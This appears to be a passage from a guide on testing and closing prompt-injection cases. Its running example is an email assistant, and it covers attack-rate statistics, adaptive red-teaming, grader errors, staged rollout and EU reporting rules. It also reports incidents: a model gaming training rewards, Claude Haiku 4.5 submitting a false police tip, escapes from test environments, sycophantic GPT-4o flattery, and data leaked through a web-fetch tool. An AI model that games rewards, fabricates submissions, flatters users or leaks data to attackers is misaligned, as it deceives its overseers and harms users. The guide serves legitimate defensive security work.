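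The improvement is real. If the true rate were still 30%, the chance of 200 failed attacks in a row would be 0.7²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³¹. But the team also wants to know how high the rate could still be, and the evidence on that is weaker than it looks.

Let *p* be the true attack success rate after the fix. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The usual 95% upper bound on the attack success rate *p* is the value at which the chance of all *n* attempts failing drops to 5%. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. For 200 attempts, the bound is 1.5%. If 1.5% of attacks still worked, all 200 attempts would fail about one time in 20, so the team can't confidently rule that rate out.

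To bound the rate below 0.1% with the 3/*n* rule, the team needs about 3,000 attempts without a single success. An automated test can run that many overnight, but a human red team probably can't.

These low rates matter because attackers can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

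| True attack success rate | Chance of a clean run of 200 | At least one success in 100 attempts | At least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 5% | 78% | Almost certain |
| 1% | 13% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 82% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 98% | 1% | 10% |

A test of 200 attempts can hardly distinguish an attack success rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, because at either rate all the attempts will usually fail. But an attacker who sends 1,000 emails would probably manage at least one theft at the higher rate and probably none at the lower.

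### Why real attacks break these assumptions

The arithmetic assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Neither is true of prompt injection.

The assumption that attempts are independent can be far off, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that when the model used a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 86% after ten attempts and practically 100% after 200. The actual figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Attacks must have succeeded quickly in some test cases and almost never in others, a difference that the 17.8% average doesn't show.

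In that case, the assumption of independence overstated what an attacker would gain from persistence. It can also make a clean test look much more reassuring than it is. Suppose the email team's 200 attempts consist of 20 hostile messages with ten tries each. If a model that resists a message once nearly always resists it again, the team has really tested 20 things. The upper bound for 20 clean trials is 14%, nearly ten times the 1.5% it would have reported. Adding more distinct messages, inboxes and user requests therefore improves the test much more than adding repeats. (Some repeats are still useful, because they reveal attacks that work only occasionally.)

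Attackers can choose a message that works and send copies of it to thousands of people, so the success rate of the best attack often matters more than the average.

Another problem with the stored attacks is that an attacker has no reason to keep using messages that have stopped working. In the Gemini study, the retrained model resisted most of the stored attacks, but the best adaptive attack still nearly always succeeded. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, got past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

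Fixed tests are still useful. They take few resources to run, can be repeated exactly, and show immediately when a new version brings back an old vulnerability. They provide strong evidence of a problem when a model fails, but only weak evidence that everything is right when it passes.

Robustness tests become less useful as models improve. One of OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2 used known prompt injection attacks. In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues said that OpenAI's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning their scores were too close to perfect to distinguish a better model from a slightly worse one.

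### Adaptive tests

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows something about the defence and can react to it. NIST calls this kind of indirect prompt injection "agent hijacking". It concluded from early experiments by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation that tests of agent hijacking need to be adaptive, because red teams can find new weaknesses in systems that already resist known attacks.

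A test is adaptive only if the attack is tailored to the defence, however sophisticated the attack program is. *The Attacker Moves Second* points out that researchers often reuse a generic attack algorithm from earlier work without adapting it to the defence they are testing. For the email assistant, an adaptive attacker would need to know that a filter reads incoming mail, find out which messages it stops, and have time to write others.

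In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Jain, Hartmann and Li measured the difference between giving an attacker one try and several. They built 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. After each attempt, the attacker sees the defender's response and can change its approach. The defender has no memory of earlier rounds, so earlier attempts can't make it more cautious.

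Jain and colleagues measured an attack success rate of between 0% and 1% when they counted only the attacker's first turn, and between 8.3% and 19.0% over 15 rounds with everything else the same. A team that tested each scenario with one message would therefore have found almost no successful attacks.

The increase may come partly from adapting and partly from simply having 15 tries. Fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time, so repetition alone could account for a good part of it. The distinction matters little to the victim, but it matters to a team designing a test, because a repeated attack is much easier to run than an adaptive one. The team can separate the two effects by giving a second attacker the same 15 attempts with no feedback.

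The choice of attacker also made a large difference. Together, three attacking models found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single attacker. The attacks were not much like those in existing benchmarks, so training a model on those benchmarks would have exposed it to few attacks of this kind.

The defending models had quite different weaknesses. Overall, attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, which the paper treats as equivalent. But in one scenario, they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 7% against GPT-5.4. The published transcripts imply 15 contests per scenario for each defender, so that is nine successes against Opus 4.6 and one against GPT-5.4. With so few contests, the 95% intervals are wide (36% to 80% and 1% to 30%, respectively), but they don't overlap.

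Agreement between scenarios on which model was safest was low, at 0.21 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A company choosing a model for its email assistant should therefore give the overall ranking little weight and run its own email scenarios.

A test that lets the attacker read the assistant's responses is a reasonable imitation of how a real attacker can practise. A real attacker can often open an account with the same product, try messages on an invented inbox, and send only the one that worked. The feedback does give the test attacker a real advantage, which might seem unfair to the defender, because someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually can't read its response.

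The adaptive test should also match what the product can do. If the assistant keeps notes between sessions, some attacks should use those notes, and some should unfold over several turns, as in the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues.

A team running such a test should record how many scenarios the attackers broke, how many attempts they had, and what they knew about the defence. "The attackers broke two of 50 scenarios within 15 rounds each" is more informative than "4%". The team should then add every successful attack to the fixed test set for the next version.

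### Results for recent models

Developers now publish prompt injection results for many new models, usually in a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which was updated in October 2026, resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect injections, the kind that threatens the email assistant, therefore succeeded nearly 300 times as often as direct ones (2.87% compared with 0.01%). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in GPT-5.6.

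The Decoder reports rates of 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable 5 on the Gray Swan test in which Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0% after 15 attempts. All three models faced the same test, so their rates can be compared, although the differences are small.

GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% and Claude Fable 5's 2.8% don't show which model is safer, because they measure different things. Anthropic's figure allows attackers 15 attempts. If OpenAI's figure is for single attempts, and those attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 35% of the time. That 35% still couldn't be compared with Anthropic's 2.8%, because the two companies used different attacks, and OpenAI's may have been much stronger.

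The published results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how much one model's figure can change with the test:

| Test of Claude Opus 4.6 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Coding tasks, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| 21 scenarios from Jain and colleagues, 15 rounds each | 8.3% |
| Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
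| Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |

Accurate figures for the same model could support both a claim that it is immune to prompt injection and a claim that attackers usually succeed. A figure is meaningful only alongside the task, the attacker, the number of attempts, the safeguards and the definition of success.

No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but the true success rate may not be zero. If those scenarios are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% upper bound on the share in which an attack would succeed is 2.3%. That bound applies only to attackers about as good as the ones in the test.

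How secure a model appears in testing depends on the attacks used, as results for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon illustrate. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, builds attacks from real attack chains and hides them in long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark in which attacks have succeeded against that model. The company has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, a buyer who had consulted every other benchmark would have found no sign that the model was vulnerable.

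Results also go out of date quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 replaced its predecessor in November 2026, and its system card has a section on prompt injection in agents (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). A company that moves to the new model should start from that section and not assume that results for Opus 5 or Fable 5 still apply. The company will still need its own tests, because no system card covers its tools, permissions and customers.

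Prompt injection tests also leave out some of the unsafe chains described earlier, in which an agent gets around a limit without an attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the source of the October figures, has separate entries on whether the models obey restrictions, respect warnings and respect automatic review. A team whose assistant has caused harm this way should build its test around the restriction the assistant ignored, since hostile messages would be irrelevant.

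### Errors in grading

A program that checks recipients rarely makes mistakes, but a language model is more likely to make them when it judges less obvious harms, such as a summary that misrepresents an invoice.

A grader's false positives distort the results more when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose a grader wrongly reports a success in 0.5% of harmless runs. In 3,000 attempts against a perfectly secure assistant, it would report about 15 successes, and the team would wrongly conclude that the fix had failed. A person can quickly correct this by reading all 15 runs.

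The grader's other error is to miss real successes, which is harder to notice because people don't normally reread the runs that passed. If the grader misses one success in five, a clean run of 200 attempts supports an upper bound of 1.9% rather than 1.5%. To estimate the miss rate, the team can mix known successes, including subtle ones, into the transcripts and count how many the grader finds. A grader that reads the whole transcript also reads the hostile text, so the team should check that this text can't cause it to mark a successful attack as a pass.

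A worse test score can reflect both grader errors and a real regression, so finding one doesn't rule out the other. In a jailbreak test of GPT-5.2, the version of the model that answers without extended reasoning scored worse than its predecessor. OpenAI traced some of the errors to the grader, but the rest appeared to be a real regression in one category of request.

OpenAI had also removed from that test the examples that all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, consistently handled safely. Removing them makes a saturated test useful again, but it also raises every model's failure rate, so the new scores aren't comparable with scores on the original test.

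### When the test set leaks into training

A held-out attack variant is no longer a fair test once it has influenced the fix. This happens most obviously when test attacks are copied into the training data by mistake, but it can also happen in less obvious ways.

How useful Google's held-back test variants are depends on how it separates them from the training examples. If a generator rewrites one hostile email 100 times and the team assigns the copies at random, each test message will closely resemble messages in the training set. A classifier could then score well just by recognising versions of that email. It is safer to keep all versions of an attack together, for example by putting every version of the bank statement email in the training set and every version of a hostile calendar invitation in the test set. Gavish does not say which method Google uses.

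A test set can also leak without entering any training data. Google's staff refine the instructions for its model-based defences by testing different versions. After 50 rounds against the same attacks, the winning instructions will partly reflect the quirks of those attacks. The solution is to hold back a final set of attacks and use it only once, after the work is finished.

Public benchmarks also end up on web pages, from which developers gather training data. Some benchmarks include a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find and exclude them, but this works only if developers do so. The simplest way to check whether training on a benchmark has raised a model's score is to test the model on new attacks written after its training ended. If it resists 99% of the old attacks and 80% of the new ones, and the new ones aren't obviously harder, the old score is probably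 partly due to familiarity.

### Ordinary tasks

The last part of the test, checking whether the assistant is still as useful, often gets the smallest budget, although small losses in usefulness are harder to measure than large gains in security. Suppose the assistant completed 90% of ordinary tasks before the fix and its true rate is now 88%. For a company with many customers, that means many more failures. But with 200 separate tasks on each version, the margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points, so the loss would be hard to distinguish from chance. Reliably detecting it would take nearly 4,000 tasks per version.

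Running the same tasks on the model before and after the fix means fewer tasks are needed, because the team can concentrate on those where the results differ. If the old version completed 12 tasks that the new one failed, and the new one completed only two that the old one failed, the fix has probably caused a problem, and reading the 12 may show what it is. The tasks should include harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a request to follow steps that a colleague emailed.

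### Choosing the pass mark first

Even an honest team can easily persuade itself that a fix has passed. If two of 500 attacks succeed, someone may decide that one involved an unrealistic inbox and the other was a fluke, then report a clean result. Both judgements may be right, but the team probably wouldn't have looked as hard for reasons to discount two failed attacks. Setting a release threshold before the test removes most of this temptation, particularly if the people who set it don't have a deadline to meet.

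The threshold should depend on the harm and on how often attackers are likely to try. If 10,000 hostile emails reach the company's customers in a year, a 1% success rate means about 100 stolen bank statements, and 0.1% means about ten. A company might reasonably accept a higher rate for deleted appointments if users can restore them.

The threshold then determines the size of the test. A team that is willing to tolerate an occasional success needs more attempts to support the same upper bound:

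| Successes in the test | Attempts needed for a bound below 1% | Attempts needed for a bound below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 470 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 6,300 |

The team should choose a row of the table before testing begins. Suppose it plans 300 attempts, one attack succeeds, and it extends the test to 470 in the hope that no more will. If attacks have a true success rate of 1% after the fix, the fix would have had about a 5% chance of passing the original test, and the extension raises that to nearly 8%. The increase is small, but it grows with every further extension.

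Testing several candidate fixes makes it more likely that a flawed one will pass. A fix that still lets 1% of attacks succeed has a 13% chance of blocking all 200 attacks in a test. If the team tests five such fixes, the chance that at least one blocks all 200 is about 51%, even though all five are equally flawed. The team should therefore test the fix it chooses on a fresh set of attacks before trusting its score. A fix adjusted after a failure also needs fresh attacks, because rerunning the same 200 would mostly show that the adjustment works against the attack that prompted it.

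A skilled attacker with unlimited time will probably find an attack that works, so a rate is a less natural threshold for the adaptive test. The team can limit the attackers' effort instead. For example, it could require that three attackers with 15 rounds each achieve a theft in at most one of 50 scenarios. For ordinary tasks, the team can set the largest drop in completion rate it would accept and make the test large enough to detect a drop of that size.

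If the company had required an upper bound of 1% for theft, the 200 unsuccessful attempts would not be enough to release the fix. Another 100 unsuccessful attempts, varied enough to count as separate trials, would meet the requirement.

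## Releasing a fix and deciding when a case is closed

Even when a fix meets its release threshold, the company behind the email assistant has tested it only on invented inboxes. Real inboxes differ, so the company needs to release the fix in a way that lets staff notice problems early and undo the change.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives the new version to a small share of customers, watches what happens, and increases the share in steps. The email company might start with its own staff, then move to 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone.

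The early stages are much better at revealing side effects than missed attacks. Suppose the company has 100,000 customers. Each gives the assistant ten tasks a week, and together they receive 10,000 hostile emails a year. In one week, the 1% group produces 10,000 tasks, which should be enough to show a fall in the completion rate from 90% to 88%. The same group receives about two hostile emails. If 1% of attacks still worked, the chance of a theft that week would be about 2%, so a week without one is almost no evidence that the assistant is secure.

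Staging also leaves most customers on the vulnerable version for longer. If thefts are already happening, the company should block mail to unknown addresses for all customers at once and stage only the retrained model.

### Version records and rollback

To roll back a release, a company needs to know what it was running before. The model's name is not enough, as with the flaw reports that Longpre and colleagues studied, because one model may run in several modes. A record for the email assistant should list the model version and mode, the system prompt, the tools, the permission rules and the filter version. It should also give the dates each combination was live and the share of customers who had it.

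Rolling back also requires the old version to be available. A company that rents its model can return to the previous one only while the vendor still offers it, so before switching, the company should find out how long that will be.

Rolling back a security fix brings back the flaw. If the retrained model starts ignoring instructions that users want it to follow and the company returns to the old model, the bank statement attack will work again. The block on unknown addresses should therefore be separate from the model so that it stays in force during a rollback.

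Whatever caused the bad behaviour also needs to change, or the next version may have the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without properly doing its tasks. They discarded three days of training, resumed from an earlier checkpoint, and changed the training tasks so that the model wouldn't learn to do this again.

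### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented rollback of a released model reversed a behavioural regression caused by OpenAI's own training, not by an attack. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

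OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

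The update passed its automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version while others kept the old one, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update.

A small trial had therefore taken place, but its result was misleading. It measured whether users liked the responses, and users often like flattery. A staged release of the email assistant could fail in the same way if staff watched only customer ratings, because a customer may be happy with a summary even though the assistant has sent their bank statement to a stranger.

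OpenAI started the full rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread user reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, including destructive ones. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from this feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

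Afterwards, OpenAI made several changes to its release process:

- It undertook to add tests for sycophancy to those it runs before a release.
- Problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality can now block a release, even when the evidence is only an expert's judgement and the A/B test looks good.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give detailed feedback.
- It will announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

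Willison (2025), who had criticised OpenAI's first statement as thin, compared this fuller account to a good postmortem after an outage. The account is a useful model for a team closing a prompt injection case, particularly because it explains why people who had noticed something wrong were overruled.

The fault was easy to notice because it appeared in ChatGPT's answers, which hundreds of millions of people were reading. An update that made ChatGPT more likely to follow malicious instructions in emails could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

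### Hosted models and downloaded copies

OpenAI could withdraw the update within about a day because it ran GPT-4o on its own servers. This control over the model had also let OpenAI change it for everybody without an announcement. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had too little information.

Silent changes are a particular problem for businesses that build on another company's model. The email company may have closed a case after measuring an attack success rate on one version, and if the vendor replaces that version, the measurement no longer applies to the product. The vendor should tell these customers what changed, when it will withdraw the old version, and which kinds of task the new version may handle differently. For a security fix, it should also give the attack success rate before and after, with the number of attempts and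 the kind of attacker. Both versions should then stay available long enough for customers to run their own tests.

A developer that has published a model's weights can release a repaired version and take down the old file, but it can't fix or remove the copies people have already downloaded. Some of those copies will be inside other products, or somebody else will have trained them further. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Paul Roetzer said of the GPT-4o case, "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back."

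A business that runs a downloaded model is better placed to roll back a change than one that rents access to a model, because it can keep the old file for as long as it likes and nobody can change the model without its knowledge. But it also has to learn about the repair, install it and repeat its tests, so ordinary security advisories remain useful for downloaded models.

### Monitoring after release

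David C advises developers to log enough to identify suspicious activity, which may mean logging the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. He also suggests watching for failed calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right.

A fix can make this easier. Suppose the rule on unknown addresses normally blocks about 20 emails a day, most of them brochures for new customers. If it blocks 300 one day, all to the same address, somebody is attacking the assistant. The rule has blocked these emails, and the team now knows which messages to look for and can check whether the attacker is also trying a route that the rule doesn't cover.

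Failed calls will not reveal every attack. If an attacker practises on their own account, the failures appear there, so the team should compare activity across accounts. And if the product has no rule against an action, the call succeeds.

One of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 was of that last kind. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia that had a police tip form, and submitted an invented account of seeing someone in the area. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general.

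Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had passed it on to investigators. They called the delay unacceptable.

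Anthropic took even longer to find the fourth of the cybersecurity incidents described earlier. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) dates it to January, but staff found it only in August. Anthropic attributes part of the wider problem to its monitoring of evaluations, which was mostly automated review of a sample of transcripts after the event. If a company reviews one transcript in ten, even a perfect reviewer will miss a single bad run nine times out of ten.

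These delays also affect how long a company should keep its logs. Full logs of the email assistant contain customers' private mail, which is a good reason to delete them quickly. But if Anthropic had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would probably never have known about the false tip. One compromise is to delete message text early and keep the tool calls, their recipients and the version record for a year.

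### Suspending an ability while the repair continues

Anthropic said in October that it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

Anthropic had done something similar in August, after the cybersecurity incidents. It paused its cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training tasks, and built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action during an evaluation, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic then restarted the evaluations and most of the training, but kept some high-risk tasks paused until someone could review them by hand.

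The August classifier might well have missed the false tip, because that model was meant to have internet access and was filling in a form. This may be why the October suspension was so much broader.

A company can suspend its own evaluations more easily than a feature that customers pay for. But the email company could still set a condition for ending its suspension, as Anthropic did for each of its own. Without one, a suspension tends to end when customers complain enough. The condition would need to be more specific than "reliably", though. For example, the email company might restore sending once its monitor has caught at least 95 of 100 planted thefts within an hour.

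### Duties to notify

Some of these events now have legal deadlines in the European Union. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of hardware and software products, has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident affecting a product's security.

According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on these duties, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event and a full notification within 72 hours. The manufacturer must then send a final report, within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available for an exploited vulnerability or within a month for a severe incident. It reports through a single platform, which passes the notification to a national response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.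 The Act also requires manufacturers to inform affected users.

Does a behavioural vulnerability count? The Commission's page doesn't mention model behaviour. However, the Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit, and nothing in that definition requires a faulty line of code. "Actively exploited" means that there is reliable evidence of a malicious actor having used the flaw, as Freshfields, a law firm, explains. On a plain reading, the rules would apply to the email assistant roughly as follows:

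| Event | Reportable under the Cyber Resilience Act? |
|---|---|
| A researcher makes the assistant leak a statement from an invented inbox | No, because no malicious actor has used the flaw |
| A criminal uses the same flaw to steal a customer's statement | Probably, as an actively exploited vulnerability |
| The assistant sends a statement to the wrong person with no attacker involved | Possibly, as a severe incident, because confidential data got out |
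| An update makes the assistant flatter its users | No, because security is unaffected |

The Act covers products, so it may not cover every hosted assistant. Sorena AI (2026) notes that some remote software controlled by the manufacturer counts as part of the product. An email app that depends on the manufacturer's own servers is probably covered, along with those servers. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model rented from another company or an assistant that exists only as a website.

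Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that a customer's complaint or a media report can start the reporting period, and that the duty to report continues after the manufacturer has stopped supporting the product. A team handling prompt injection could miss the deadline, because an attack that works half the time may take days to reproduce properly and the early warning is due within one day. The company should decide in advance who judges whether a complaint is credible enough to start the period, and should expect to send the warning before it understands the flaw.

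Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. This duty applies whether the cause was an injection, a code fault or a model error. Providers don't have to report a dangerous flaw under this article if it has caused no such harm.

For now, Article 73 has little practical effect. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists incident reporting among the high-risk duties that lawmakers agreed to postpone. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws. Even then, an ordinary email assistant probably won't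 count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applications probably will. Separately, Article 55 already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

For a stolen bank statement, EU data protection law may matter more than either of the newer laws. The theft is a breach of personal data, which a company must normally report to its regulator within 72 hours.

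### Four ways to close a case

Four closing states, in place of a single "fixed", cover most of these cases:

| State | Example from the email assistant | What to keep on file |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by design | Software prevents it from sending mail to any address the user didn't choose | The rule, and an automatic test that the rule is still in force |
| Reduced to a measured rate | A retrained model still sends out statements, in fewer than 1% of attempts | The test, the attackers, the number of attempts, the upper bound and the date |
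| Accepted as residual risk | Hostile mail can still distort a summary, and the company has decided to live with that | Who accepted the risk, why, and when they will look at it again |
| Feature withdrawn | The company stops offering to send mail at all | What would have to change before the feature could return |

"Removed by design" should describe a route to harm rather than the model. Willison (2026) gives an example from July. Claude's tool for reading web pages was restricted to certain addresses, to stop hostile text from making Claude leak private data in a web address. But the restriction allowed links on pages the tool had already fetched, and a researcher, Ayush Paul, used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed this route by removing the tool's ability to follow those links.

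A case that ends with a measured rate also leaves a residual risk that somebody has to accept. Engineers can establish that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, but the person responsible for any losses must decide whether that rate is tolerable when bank statements are at risk.

One report can need more than one closing status. A fix may make the theft of statements impossible by design but only make the deletion of appointments rarer. A single status would hide the fact that appointments can still be deleted.

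The person who closes a case should also not be the only one to check it. When Anthropic reviewed its training tasks, it found that people had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in use longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Cases closed as "could not reproduce" should be treated with as much suspicion as dismissed warnings.

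### What should reopen a case

*AI Insights* recommends retesting safeguards after updates to software packages and data pipelines, as well as after a new model version, and automating the tests so that they run continuously.

New tools are easy to overlook because they can bring back a vulnerability even while the original fix still works. Suppose the company closed the bank statement case by blocking mail to unknown addresses, and six months later it lets the assistant create calendar events. An event can include outside guests, and the calendar service emails them the event's description. A hostile message could now make the assistant put account details in an invitation. The automatic test for the mail block would still pass, because the block itself still works.

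To catch this, the team can record what each closure depends on. The entry for the bank statement case might read: "Closed because email is the only way the assistant can send text to an outsider." Whoever adds the calendar tool can search for such entries and find that this one is no longer true. A case closed at a measured rate may depend on a filter, and the team should reopen it if somebody switches the filter off because it blocks newsletters.

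Other triggers for reopening a case come from outside the company, such as a new wording of the attack that works, a published attack on a similar product, or an unexplained rise in blocked calls. Because a vendor may change a hosted model without notice, the team should also run its fixed test set on a schedule, perhaps weekly, even when nothing seems to have changed. If the attack success rate was 0.5% when a case was closed and later climbs to 4%, the team should reopen the case before looking for the cause.
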